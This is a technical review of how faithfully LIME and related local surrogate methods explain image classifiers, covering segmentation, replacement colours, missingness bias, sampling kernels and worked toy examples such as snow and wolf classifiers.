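# Faithfulness of local surrogate explanations for image and embedding-based models

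## What a local surrogate explanation is, and what it means for one to be faithful

A local surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain a single output of a complex one. The method makes many altered copies of one input, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs. This simple model is the local surrogate, and its coefficients serve as reasons for the original output. A feature with a large positive coefficient counts as one that raised the output. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

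In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue that LIME is often mistaken for the whole family of local surrogate methods, when it is only one member. They split any such method into three parts that can each be replaced: a description of the input that people can read, a way of sampling altered copies, and a simple model to fit to them. These methods are attractive partly because they might expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Whether they can depends on how closely the explanation matches what the model does.

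A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class, often a probability. It is a black box when nobody can follow how it computes these scores, either because its owner withholds the details or because it has millions of parameters. LIME is called model-agnostic because it only has to send the classifier images and collect the scores.

Many image models work in two stages. An encoder network turns the image into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and a smaller network called the head turns that vector into a score. For example, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, froze six pretrained encoders and trained a small head on each to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. The individual entries of an embedding mean nothing to a person, so a list of the important ones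 would explain little. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, the counterpart for text.

LIME therefore describes the image by its superpixels, although the classifier still receives only pixels. A superpixel is a connected patch of similar pixels, such as a piece of sky, that LIME treats as a single feature it can show or hide. The list of these on/off features is called the interpretable representation. An image cut into 60 superpixels is represented by a string of 60 ones, and a copy with two patches hidden has zeros in those two positions.

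A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses bird photographs as an example. Waterbirds tend to appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a model can do well in training by judging the background, then fail on a landbird in front of a lake. This correlation exists in the world, but data collection can create others, such as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Both kinds of feature do harm once a model relies on them, and this reliance is the learned bias discussed below.

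### How LIME explains one image

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the standard LIME software package processes an image in five steps.

1. Divide the image. A segmentation algorithm cuts it into superpixels, typically somewhere around a hundred.
2. Hide random regions. For each new copy the program tosses a fair coin for every superpixel and paints over the ones that lose, by default with the superpixel's own average colour. The result is a perturbed sample, and the colour or content that covers a hidden region is its replacement value.
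3. Query the model. The classifier scores every perturbed sample for the class under explanation. A second class needs a second explanation.
4. Weight the samples. A function called the locality kernel gives more weight to copies with fewer hidden regions, since these are closer to the original.
5. Fit a sparse linear model. A regression looks for one coefficient per superpixel, plus a constant, such that adding up the coefficients of the visible superpixels comes as near as possible to the classifier's scores. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the model sparse by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero coefficients. The package by default fits a coefficient for every superpixel, and the user then usually highlights the five largest positive ones.

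*Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that each coefficient approximates what its superpixel contributed to the prediction on the original image. This is an inference, because the regression measures how scores vary across partly hidden copies of the image. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the exact quantity for a very wide kernel, where all samples count equally. A superpixel's coefficient then approaches twice the difference between the mean score of the copies that show it and the mean score of all copies. Since each superpixel is visible half the time, this equals the mean score with the superpixel visible minus the mean score with it hidden.

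Because of the coin tosses, two runs on the same picture can also give different explanations. The method's stability is how similar the explanations from repeated runs are, and it is separate from the properties discussed below.

### The objective behind the steps

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the image and f is the black-box model, with f(x) its score for the chosen class. G is the set of simple models that the method allows, and g is one of them. The loss L measures how badly g reproduces f in the neighbourhood defined by the locality kernel πₓ. Ω(g) measures how complex g is, which for a linear model can be the number of non-zero coefficients. The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the lowest sum of L and Ω(g).

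For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed samples. For each sample, f takes the altered image, z, and g takes its string of ones and zeros, z′. The output g(z′) is the dot product of z′ and the coefficient vector w. A sample on which the surrogate is off by 0.2 adds 0.04 times its weight to the loss. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and to infinity beyond that. An exact solution is intractable, so their algorithm first selects K features with Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those K features by ordinary least squares.

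Both formulas use f only through its outputs on the perturbed samples, and the minimisation favours surrogates that agree with f on those samples. Drawing conclusions from the coefficients about f's internal workings, or about its behaviour on other images, needs further argument.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), fits a linear surrogate of the same form but drops the complexity term and changes the sample weights. It gives infinite weight to two copies, one with everything shown and one with everything hidden, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. With the new weights, the coefficients are Shapley values from game theory. Each region's coefficient is the change in score when that region appears, averaged over all orders in which the regions could appear. Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's choice of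 kernel and penalty as heuristic, and prove that theirs is the only choice whose coefficients always add up to the model's output and never fall when a feature's contribution rises.

### Fit, faithfulness and the discovery of a bias

The literature often conflates three properties of a local surrogate explanation. Surrogate fidelity is how well the surrogate reproduces the model's scores on the perturbed samples. Researchers often report it as R², the share of the variation in those scores that the surrogate accounts for. An explanation is faithful if the surrogate's coefficients identify what the model's output depends on for the real image. The third property is whether a person can learn from the explanation that the model has a bias. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful, and a faithful explanation may still not help a person recognize a bias.

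Part of the difficulty is that papers use "faithful" in different senses. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and note that other writers use "fidelity" as a synonym. Ribeiro and colleagues use "faithful" in two senses. In their formula it means closeness of fit on the samples. In their experiments on product reviews it means recall, the share of the features used by the classifier that the explanation recovers. They trained classifiers that use at most ten features per review, so that those features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) treats high fidelity on the neighbourhood data as a sign of "a trustworthy representation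 of the model's local behavior".

Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that when a surrogate approximates the model badly, its coefficients cannot count as an explanation of the model. In their own experiments, the average R² ranged from about 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the encoder, so at the low end more than half of the variation was unexplained. They advise caution in reading the maps.

A surrogate can fit the perturbed samples perfectly and still be unfaithful. Suppose a waterbird classifier's score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the lower part of the picture is blue, plus 0.2 if the bird's barred wing is visible. A duck on calm water gets 0.9. Suppose also that the water forms one superpixel of perfectly even blue and the wing forms another. LIME hides the water by painting it in its own average colour, which leaves it unchanged, while hiding the wing erases the bars. Every perturbed sample therefore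 scores 0.7, plus 0.2 when the wing is visible. A linear surrogate can match this exactly, with a coefficient of 0.2 for the wing and zero for the water. Yet if the lake were green, the score would drop from 0.9 to 0.3. With flat grey as the replacement value, the water gets a coefficient of 0.6. R² is 1 for both explanations, but only the second is faithful. Garreau and Mardaoui use their formula to show more generally that an important superpixel may receive a coefficient near zero if its replacement resembles it.

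Measurements on real models support this, though less clearly. When Re Depaolini and Hasson combined their models into an ensemble, LIME surrogates reached an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, but the LIME maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking small patches of the image and recording the drop in the ensemble's score. They concluded that LIME was no substitute for the slower masking method. The comparison covered a small sample of images, and masking introduces its own distortions, so the result shows that the two methods disagree when the surrogate fits moderately well, but not which one is wrong. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when one language model can stand in for another, also points out that two models can agree on outputs while different inputs drive them, and calls this a critical failure for explanation by surrogate.

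*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a rival definition that brings fit and faithfulness closer. It calls an explanation faithful if people who have seen it can better predict the model's output on related inputs, and it presents the loss in LIME and SHAP as a version of that test. This standard seems reasonable, but it depends on which inputs count as related. In the duck example, the surrogate with a zero for water predicts every perturbed copy perfectly but fails on the green lake, which is the case that matters to someone looking for a shortcut. Shanklin and colleagues show more generally that accepted criteria of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and they argue that the choice of criterion must be justified by the intended use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that no approximation will be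 faithful everywhere. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

Now suppose the duck's explanation is the good one, with 0.6 for the water. A person still might not learn of a bias from it. The highlighted patch shows where the evidence lies but not what it is. If a photographer's signature sat in the corner of the lake, the map would look the same whether the model relied on the signature or on the blue water. The person must also know the intended task because, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes, the water is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one for someone sorting pictures by habitat. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training methods that use explanations to steer a model, reports that one such method could make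 models more robust to changes in a shortcut while lowering the fidelity of their explanations. It concludes that higher fidelity means a better picture of the model's current decision process, whether or not that process uses the intended evidence.

People can also benefit from unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Ribeiro and colleagues tested people with a classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves, and most named this bias after seeing explanations. For the same reason, such success is evidence that an explanation is useful, but only indirect evidence that it is faithful.

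A bias also concerns a model's behaviour over many images, while a local surrogate describes its behaviour around one. Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters across the data may not matter for a particular input, and vice versa. They proposed showing the user several explanations that together cover the features that matter most often. This works for text because the same words recur across documents. Superpixels do not recur across photographs in this way, and they left the selection of images as an open problem.

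## Dividing an image into regions and hiding them

A segmentation algorithm computes new superpixels for each image, so they do not recur across photographs. The algorithm uses only the image's pixels, so LIME determines which regions can receive a coefficient before it queries the classifier.

### How Quickshift and SLIC form superpixels

Quickshift and SLIC are two common algorithms for dividing an image into regions. Both treat a pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour, so two pixels are close if they are near each other in the picture and similar in colour.

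Quickshift is the default in LIME's software package. It estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in this five-dimensional space, then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. The links form chains that lead to local peaks in density. Quickshift then cuts every link longer than a maximum length, and each group of pixels that remains linked becomes a superpixel. The user chooses this maximum and the width of the neighbourhood for the density estimate. The number of superpixels depends on the image and these settings, and their sizes can differ widely.

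With SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), the user chooses the approximate number of regions. If the user asks for 49, the algorithm spreads 49 centres over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in position and colour. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving much. A compactness setting controls how much position counts relative to colour, so high values produce nearly square tiles and low values produce ragged regions that follow edges.

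Neither algorithm uses information about objects. This caused problems in work on medical images, which led to *LIMEcraft* (2021), a version of LIME that lets users draw regions by hand. *LIMEcraft* reports that LIME's division of an image becomes unacceptable when the image is noisy or one object partly covers another. Noise also produces superpixels of very different sizes, which changes the areas that LIME marks as relevant.

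Whether another algorithm does better than Quickshift depends on the task. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared Quickshift with SLIC and two other algorithms in a case study on malaria. Compact watershed, which cuts the image into small pieces of even size, gave the best results, and all three alternatives picked out fewer irrelevant areas than Quickshift. The paper warns that small, even pieces might do worse where the important features are large and uneven, and it recommends that experts in each field evaluate the algorithms. This advice calls for some caution when the goal is to find a bias, because a model can rely on areas that are irrelevant to malaria.

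### What the division allows an explanation to express

For an image with *d* superpixels, the surrogate has *d* coefficients and there are 2^*d* possible perturbed samples. The number of superpixels also affects how well the surrogate fits. Each superpixel has a single coefficient, so the explanation cannot show which parts of a large superpixel mattered.

Small regions can make an important object look unimportant. Suppose a dog classifier gives a score of 0.7 if any part of the dog is visible, plus 0.2 if the sofa behind it is visible. If the dog is one region and the sofa another, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, a difference of mean scores, gives them coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2. If the dog is instead divided into four regions, hiding one of them rarely matters, because the score drops by 0.7 only if the other three are hidden too, which happens in one of every eight copies where that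 region is hidden. Each piece of the dog then gets a coefficient of about 0.09, and the sofa, still at 0.2, becomes the most important region. A user checking the model for shortcuts might conclude that it relies mainly on the sofa, even though the model has not changed.

Each piece would also get a coefficient of 0.09 if the classifier needed all four to recognize the dog, so the user cannot tell from the coefficients alone whether the pieces can substitute for one another or are all necessary.

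This representation cannot capture some properties of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain because the tint is in every region. If the model can still detect the tint from the remaining regions, hiding a few changes nothing and every coefficient is close to zero. If the score instead depends on the amount of sepia in the picture, the coefficients follow the sizes of the regions, and the largest region looks most important. The package's default replacement makes this worse, because a brown region painted in its own average colour is still brown. Using smaller regions would not help, since colour would still not be one of the features. The same limit applies to a model that has learned shortcuts such as recognizing a particular camera by its noise or a particular hospital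 by the overall contrast of its scans.

### How much the choice of regions matters

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compares the effect of how an image is divided with the effects of other steps. It separates five methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, into their component steps. Each method hides parts of an image and computes a value for each region from the model's scores for the altered copies. The methods use different formulas for this value. For example, RISE gives a region the average score of the copies in which it is visible, while LIME gives it a regression coefficient.

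They combined these formulas with different ways of dividing the image and choosing which regions to hide, and ran the resulting combinations, more than 300 in all, on three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The test images were one from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image using either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres, so the number of regions stayed about the same.

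They graded each explanation by gradually covering the image, once starting with the pixels the explanation ranked least important and once with those it ranked most important. If the ranking is good, the model's score stays high when the unimportant pixels are covered first and drops quickly when the important ones are. The grade is the difference between the average scores for the two orders, in percentage points.

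With LIME's formula, replacing the grid with SLIC regions raised the average grade from 15.0 to 17.4. The choice of formula mattered less. With SLIC regions, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and a fourth formula all scored between 17.1 and 18.0. The fifth scored lower, but it could be tested only with weaker ways of sampling. The improvement from SLIC is plausible because a grid cell often holds part of an object and some background, while a SLIC region tends to stop at the edge between them.

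The paper's title is right that segmentation matters more than the formula, but the number of samples mattered more than either. With LIME's formula, increasing the random samples from 50 to 400 raised the average grade from 6.8 to 24.1. The study used one replacement colour throughout, so it gives no evidence about which way of hiding a region works best. Its grading also covers pixels with a flat average colour, so an error shared by the explanation and the test could go unnoticed.

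### Regions that look sensible to people

Regions that follow whole objects might help more than regions that only follow edges. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) tested this in *Beyond Pixels* with DSEG-LIME, which takes its regions from Segment Anything (SAM). SAM is a segmentation foundation model, a large network that can outline objects in many kinds of pictures because it was trained on a very large set of images.

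SAM returns overlapping regions at several scales, such as a car, its doors and its windscreen. DSEG-LIME discards regions of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below wholes. It takes the top level, adds any leftover pixels to the nearest region, and runs LIME as usual. If the user wants more detail, it splits the regions with the highest coefficients into their parts and runs LIME again.

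The evaluation used 100 images and 256 perturbed samples per image. Knab and colleagues adjusted the other segmentation algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, with an average of 21 per image. In one test, they hid the regions that an explanation highlighted, at most three per image, and checked whether the network's prediction changed. The table shows how many of the 100 images passed this test with plain LIME.

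| Network | DSEG-LIME | SLIC | Quickshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 33 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 31 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 62 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 62 |

DSEG-LIME did best on all four networks, but its lead over SLIC ranged from three images to 33. Its explanations also covered somewhat more of the image than the others did, and hiding a larger area is more likely to change a prediction regardless of what the area contains.

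Another test removed regions one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured how much confidence the network kept until its prediction changed. DSEG-LIME scored 1.12 on EfficientNetB4, worse than SLIC's 0.81 (lower is better). With plain LIME, DSEG did not beat SLIC on any of the four networks, although it beat SLIC on all four with three modified versions of LIME.

These results do not show that explanations built from regions people recognize are more faithful to the model. ImageNet photographs usually contain the labeled object, and a competent classifier's prediction will often change when the whole object is hidden. An explanation made of object-shaped regions can therefore pass the test by highlighting the object, without identifying which of its features the model used.

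The results for smaller regions support this reading. When Knab and colleagues went one level down DSEG-LIME's tree on EfficientNetB4, hiding the highlighted regions changed 45 predictions, compared with 39 for SLIC. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved 63 predictions for DSEG-LIME and 74 for SLIC. Yet the lower level can be more informative. For a cross between a horse and a zebra that the network labelled a zebra, the top level highlighted the entire animal, while the lower level highlighted the zebra-like patterns.

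In a study with 87 participants and 20 images, people preferred the object-shaped regions. DSEG-LIME received an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for Quickshift. But the participants judged how well an explanation matched their intuitive understanding of the predicted class, and they could not see what the network relied on. A faithful explanation of a biased model should often look wrong to them. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations that seem intuitive may not reflect how a model works, so they added the quantitative tests.

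DSEG-LIME's size limit could also conceal a shortcut. A tag or code smaller than 500 pixels (about 22 by 22) becomes part of a neighbouring region, so the explanation cannot single it out unless the user lowers the limit. SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. It returned a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as one region, which left LIME with nothing to compare, while SLIC still divided the picture.

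*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) instead divides the image to suit the question the explanation is meant to answer. Its method generates a version of the image that belongs to a contrasting class chosen by the user, then uses the differences between the two images to guide the division. This connects the regions to the decision, which Quickshift and SLIC do not do. However, an image generator produces the differences, and the classifier may rely on only some of them.

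### What to put in place of a hidden region

A user can delete a word from a sentence and send the rest to a text classifier, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to fill each region it hides with other pixel values. The region's coefficient then measures the effect of that particular replacement, which may differ from the effect of the region's absence.

The simplest replacement is a fixed colour. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, and black is also popular. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trace the preference for black to an assumption that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. They consider the choice arbitrary if a model adds constants to its inputs or if black covers only part of the image. Many image models subtract the average colour of the training data before they process a picture, so that average,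 a greyish tone for ImageNet, becomes zero. Pihlgren and Främling used the average colour for this reason.

Any fixed colour hides some regions badly, such as a night sky replaced with black or asphalt replaced with grey. As with the water in the duck example, a region that resembles its replacement gets a coefficient close to zero, however much the model depends on it.

Painting each region in its own average colour makes this problem systematic. The replacement removes texture but keeps the overall colour, so it cannot hide a region that is already uniform. Fresh snow, for example, already has its average colour almost everywhere, so hiding it requires a different colour, such as black.

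The effect of the replacement colour also depends on how the image is divided. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested several replacement colours at different region sizes. It found that using each region's average colour gave different behaviour from all the other colours, including a random one, and that the gap changed with region size. This is expected, because smaller regions are more uniform, so their average colours preserve more of the picture. If every region were a single pixel, the replacement would change nothing. The paper concludes that users should avoid average-colour replacement, although it is the default in LIME's package.

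Choosing another colour is not enough. *Inpainting Insights* tried eight rules for choosing the colour, including black, the average colour of the whole image, the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels and the median colour along the image's border. Some helped in particular cases, but on a photograph of a plaster, which ImageNet labels a band-aid, LIME failed to mark the plaster as the most important region under any of the eight. The paper gives two general reasons why LIME misses features: the replacement can resemble the original, or the outline of a superpixel can reveal what was there. For example, a plaster-shaped patch still looks somewhat like a plaster in any colour.

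Blurring a region avoids hard borders but leaves information behind. Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet pictures and could still roughly make out what they showed. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which looks for small sets of patches that are sufficient for a prediction, explained more images with a given number of patches when it blurred the rest of the image than when it blacked it out. It notes that blur avoids the artificial boundaries black creates. But the blurred background may also have supplied some of the evidence, in which case the patches were less sufficient than they seemed.

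The remaining option is to fill the hidden regions with generated content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes LIME-G, which replaces LIME's grey patches with synthesized content because the grey samples look unrealistic, and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. *Inpainting Insights* proposes a similar method, LILI, which found the plaster that the eight colour rules missed.

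A generator makes the samples look more like photographs, but the explanation then also depends on how the generator fills each gap to match the surroundings. If LIME hides part of a lake, the generator may well paint more lake, and the water will again receive too little weight. A stamp in the corner of a photograph is easier to remove because the generator is unlikely to draw another one based on the surroundings. Generated content is therefore likely to work better for a small foreign object than for a background that extends across many regions.

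### How filled images mislead the classifier

A replacement can also change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to what it covers. LIME randomly hides about half of the superpixels in a typical sample, and a picture covered in flat patches is unlike the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* points out that replacing even one segment with black can take the whole image outside the training distribution. The classifier's score for such an image may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

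Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias and studied it by comparing a convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and cannot skip a removed region. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a token, a vector that also records the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can remove a patch by dropping its token instead of painting over it.

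Jain and colleagues mainly compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. With half of each image removed, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes.

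ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares affected its predictions more than the loss of content did. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. ViT-S tended to keep its original prediction or switch to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug.

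These results held for other convolutional networks and for several other replacements, including random colours and the average colour of the dataset. Blur reduced but did not remove the bias in ResNet-50, and very large patches also weakened it. The bias also appeared when SLIC superpixels replaced the square patches, so the finding is directly relevant to LIME.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight different replacement colours and compared the regions it ranked as most important. For ResNet-50, the explanations overlapped almost as little as random ones. ViT-S with dropped tokens gave identical explanations, but only because the procedure uses no replacement colour. This removes one arbitrary choice but does not show that the explanations are faithful.

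Better evidence comes from a further experiment, which removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. On ViT-S, the model's own LIME explanation changed predictions fastest, followed by the explanation from a second ViT-S trained with a different random seed. Random explanations and those made for ResNet-50 had little effect. On ResNet-50, all four kinds of explanation, including random ones, changed predictions at about the same rate. The test itself blacks out regions and so suffers from the same bias, which means this result shows only that the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones on ResNet-50, not that LIME's explanations were no better than random.

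Jain and colleagues also removed people from photographs and checked whether the networks still recognized the other objects. ViT-S changed its predictions for those objects less than ResNet-50 did, which they count in its favour. But a model that has learned to associate people with, say, tennis rackets should change its prediction when the person disappears. Someone looking for a bias needs to separate this dependence from the effect of the black patches, and the experiment cannot do that.

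Missingness bias arises unintentionally, but researchers have also shown how to deliberately build a model so that such explanations do not reveal its bias.

One remedy is to train the model on partly hidden images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, the bias shrank and the retrained model's own LIME explanation outperformed the others in the removal test. Similar retraining changed little for ViT-S, which is some evidence that the ordinary model already handles dropped tokens well. However, a retrained convolutional network is not the model the user wanted to explain, and it may rely on different features.

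Dropping tokens leaves the trained model unchanged, but it requires changing how the model processes its input, so users who can only submit images and collect scores cannot do it. Token patches also do not line up exactly with superpixels. Jain and colleagues dropped a token if any part of its patch belonged to a hidden superpixel, so they removed slightly more of the image than the hidden superpixels covered. They also ran ViT-S on images with blacked-out pixels. It showed more bias than with dropped tokens but less than ResNet-50, so part of its advantage over ResNet-50 comes from the type of network.

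## Sampling, weighting and fitting the surrogate

Once LIME has its regions and a replacement value, it decides which regions to hide in each sample, how much each sample counts, and which coefficients fit best. Garreau and Mardaoui list the default settings of the image package. The program draws 1,000 samples and shows each region with probability 1/2. It represents a sample as a string of ones and zeros, and measures the cosine distance from that string to the original's string of ones. If a share *u* of the regions stays visible, this distance is 1 − √*u*. The locality kernel then turns the distance into a weight:

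π = exp(−(1 − √u)² / (2ν²))

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. A sample's weight depends only on how many regions it hides, so hiding a region that fills a third of the image lowers the weight no more than hiding a tiny one.

### How local the default samples are

The default settings produce almost no samples that differ only slightly from the original, although the word "local" suggests they would. The table shows this for an image with 100 regions.

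| Regions kept | Distance | Weight | Chance that a sample keeps at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 54% |
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 75 | 0.13 | 0.87 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.98 | about 1.5 in 10^17 |

About 96% of samples keep between 40 and 60 regions, and their weights differ by at most a factor of two. Weighting therefore raises the average number of visible regions only from 50 to about 51. The kernel would give more weight to a copy with 90 visible regions, but in practice the program never draws one. Using only 20 regions barely helps, because only about one sample in 5,000 then keeps 18 or more.

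Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured the distance in pixel values instead. On ImageNet photographs, LIME's samples were about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-black image is, the same ratio as blacking out half of an evenly bright picture would give. They argue that weights cannot make an explanation local if the samples are far from the original.

Other software uses different settings. According to SLDS-LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*, Ribeiro and colleagues recommended Euclidean distance for images. DEEL-AI's explanation library uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45 and only 150 samples. According to its documentation, a width unsuited to the input size pushes all similarities towards zero. The DIANNA library's LIME wrapper, *lime_image*, sets the width to 25 and draws 5,000 samples. If that width were used with cosine distance, which cannot exceed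 1 here, every weight would be at least 0.999 and the kernel would have almost no effect. Two papers that report "LIME explanations" may therefore have used quite different neighbourhoods.

### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients settle around a fixed set of values as the number of samples grows, provided the model's score is bounded. The number of samples their proof requires grows with *d*⁷ and with e^(4/ν²), where *d* is the number of regions and ν is the width. At the default width, e^(4/ν²) alone is about 6 × 10^27, so the theorem shows that a limit exists, but not that 1,000 samples come close to it. In their experiments with very simple models, the coefficients from 1,000 samples did match the predicted values well.

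They also give the limit explicitly. For region *j* it is

βⱼ = (1/c) · [ σ₁ E(πf) + σ₂ E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σ E(πzₖf) ]

Here E is the average over all possible samples, *f* is the model's score for a sample, π is the sample's weight, and *zⱼ* is 1 if region *j* is visible and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the other regions. The constants *c*, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width. As the kernel widens, every weight tends to 1 and the constants tend to 1/4, −1/2, 1 and 0 respectively. The formula then reduces to the difference between the mean scores with region *j* shown and hidden. Because the default kernel has so little effect, this difference is also a reasonable guide to the coefficients users see in practice.

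The formula implies that explanations add up: if a model's score is the sum of two parts, its coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for each part. It also gives a simple answer for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number and adds up the results. A region's coefficient is then

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (ξᵤ − rᵤ)

where the sum runs over the region's pixels, λᵤ is the model's multiplier for pixel *u*, ξᵤ is the pixel's original value and rᵤ is its replacement value. This is exactly how much the score falls when LIME replaces the region. The kernel width drops out, because a linear model behaves the same way near the image and far from it.

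This result is reassuring about the regression step, but replacing a region's pixels with their average colour can still hide a feature completely. If the model multiplies every pixel in the region by the same number, the differences ξᵤ − rᵤ cancel out and the coefficient is exactly zero.

Real networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them with linear models and applied the same formula. They averaged the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, along a straight path between the original and the replacement image. Each superpixel's resulting coefficient is the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Integrated gradients is an established explanation method that requires access to the model's derivatives.

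They then compared the two methods' five highest-ranked superpixels on 1,000 images for each network. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On small CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and fell to 0.71 for the deepest of three convolutional networks. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Random lists would score about 0.05, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but at 0.35 the lists share only two or three of their five superpixels.

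The linear approximation therefore accounts for much of LIME's output on small networks but less of it on large ones. Agreement between the methods is also weak evidence that either is faithful, since both compare the image with the same replacement and can share the errors it introduces.

### Redundant evidence: snow and fur

LIME can also go wrong even when the replacement works perfectly and the number of samples is unlimited. Suppose a classifier adds 0.9 to its "wolf" score if any of six snow regions is visible, and 0.1 if the region with the animal's fur is visible. The original image scores 1.0, and 90% of that comes from snow.

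Without the kernel weights, each coefficient is a difference between two means. As with the dog divided into four regions, hiding one snow region matters only if the others are hidden too, which happens in one of every 32 samples. Each snow region therefore gets a coefficient of 0.9/32, or about 0.028, while the fur region gets its full 0.1 and ranks first.

The six snow coefficients add up to only 0.17. Most of the missing amount is in the surrogate's constant term, which is about 0.80 and does not appear on the map. The surrogate would therefore predict about 0.80 for a picture with everything hidden, although the classifier gives that picture a score of zero. The surrogate's R² is about 0.25, so it leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. More samples would not change these figures, because they are the values the fit converges to.

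A more local kernel would not help either. If the fit used only the original image and the copies with one region hidden, each coefficient would equal the drop in score from hiding that region alone. Hiding one patch of snow leaves five others visible, so the score would not drop and every snow region would get a coefficient of zero. The default kernel moves the coefficients slightly toward these values.

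KernelSHAP gives a different ranking. Whatever order the regions are added in, the first of the six snow regions adds 0.9 and the other five add nothing. Each of the six is equally likely to come first, so each gets 0.15. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies that show almost everything or almost nothing. With seven regions, a copy that shows one region counts ten times as much as a copy that shows three. The model's dependence on snow shows up in the copies with very little visible.

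| Method | Each snow region | Fur | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, all samples weighted equally | 0.028 | 0.10 | Fur |
| Only copies with at most one hidden region | 0 | 0.10 | Fur |
| KernelSHAP | 0.15 | 0.10 | Snow |
| Equal weights, snow merged into one region | 0.90 | 0.10 | Snow |

All four rows describe the same classifier, and each number is the right answer to some question about it. But the user wants to know what the score depends on, and the first two rows give the wrong feature.

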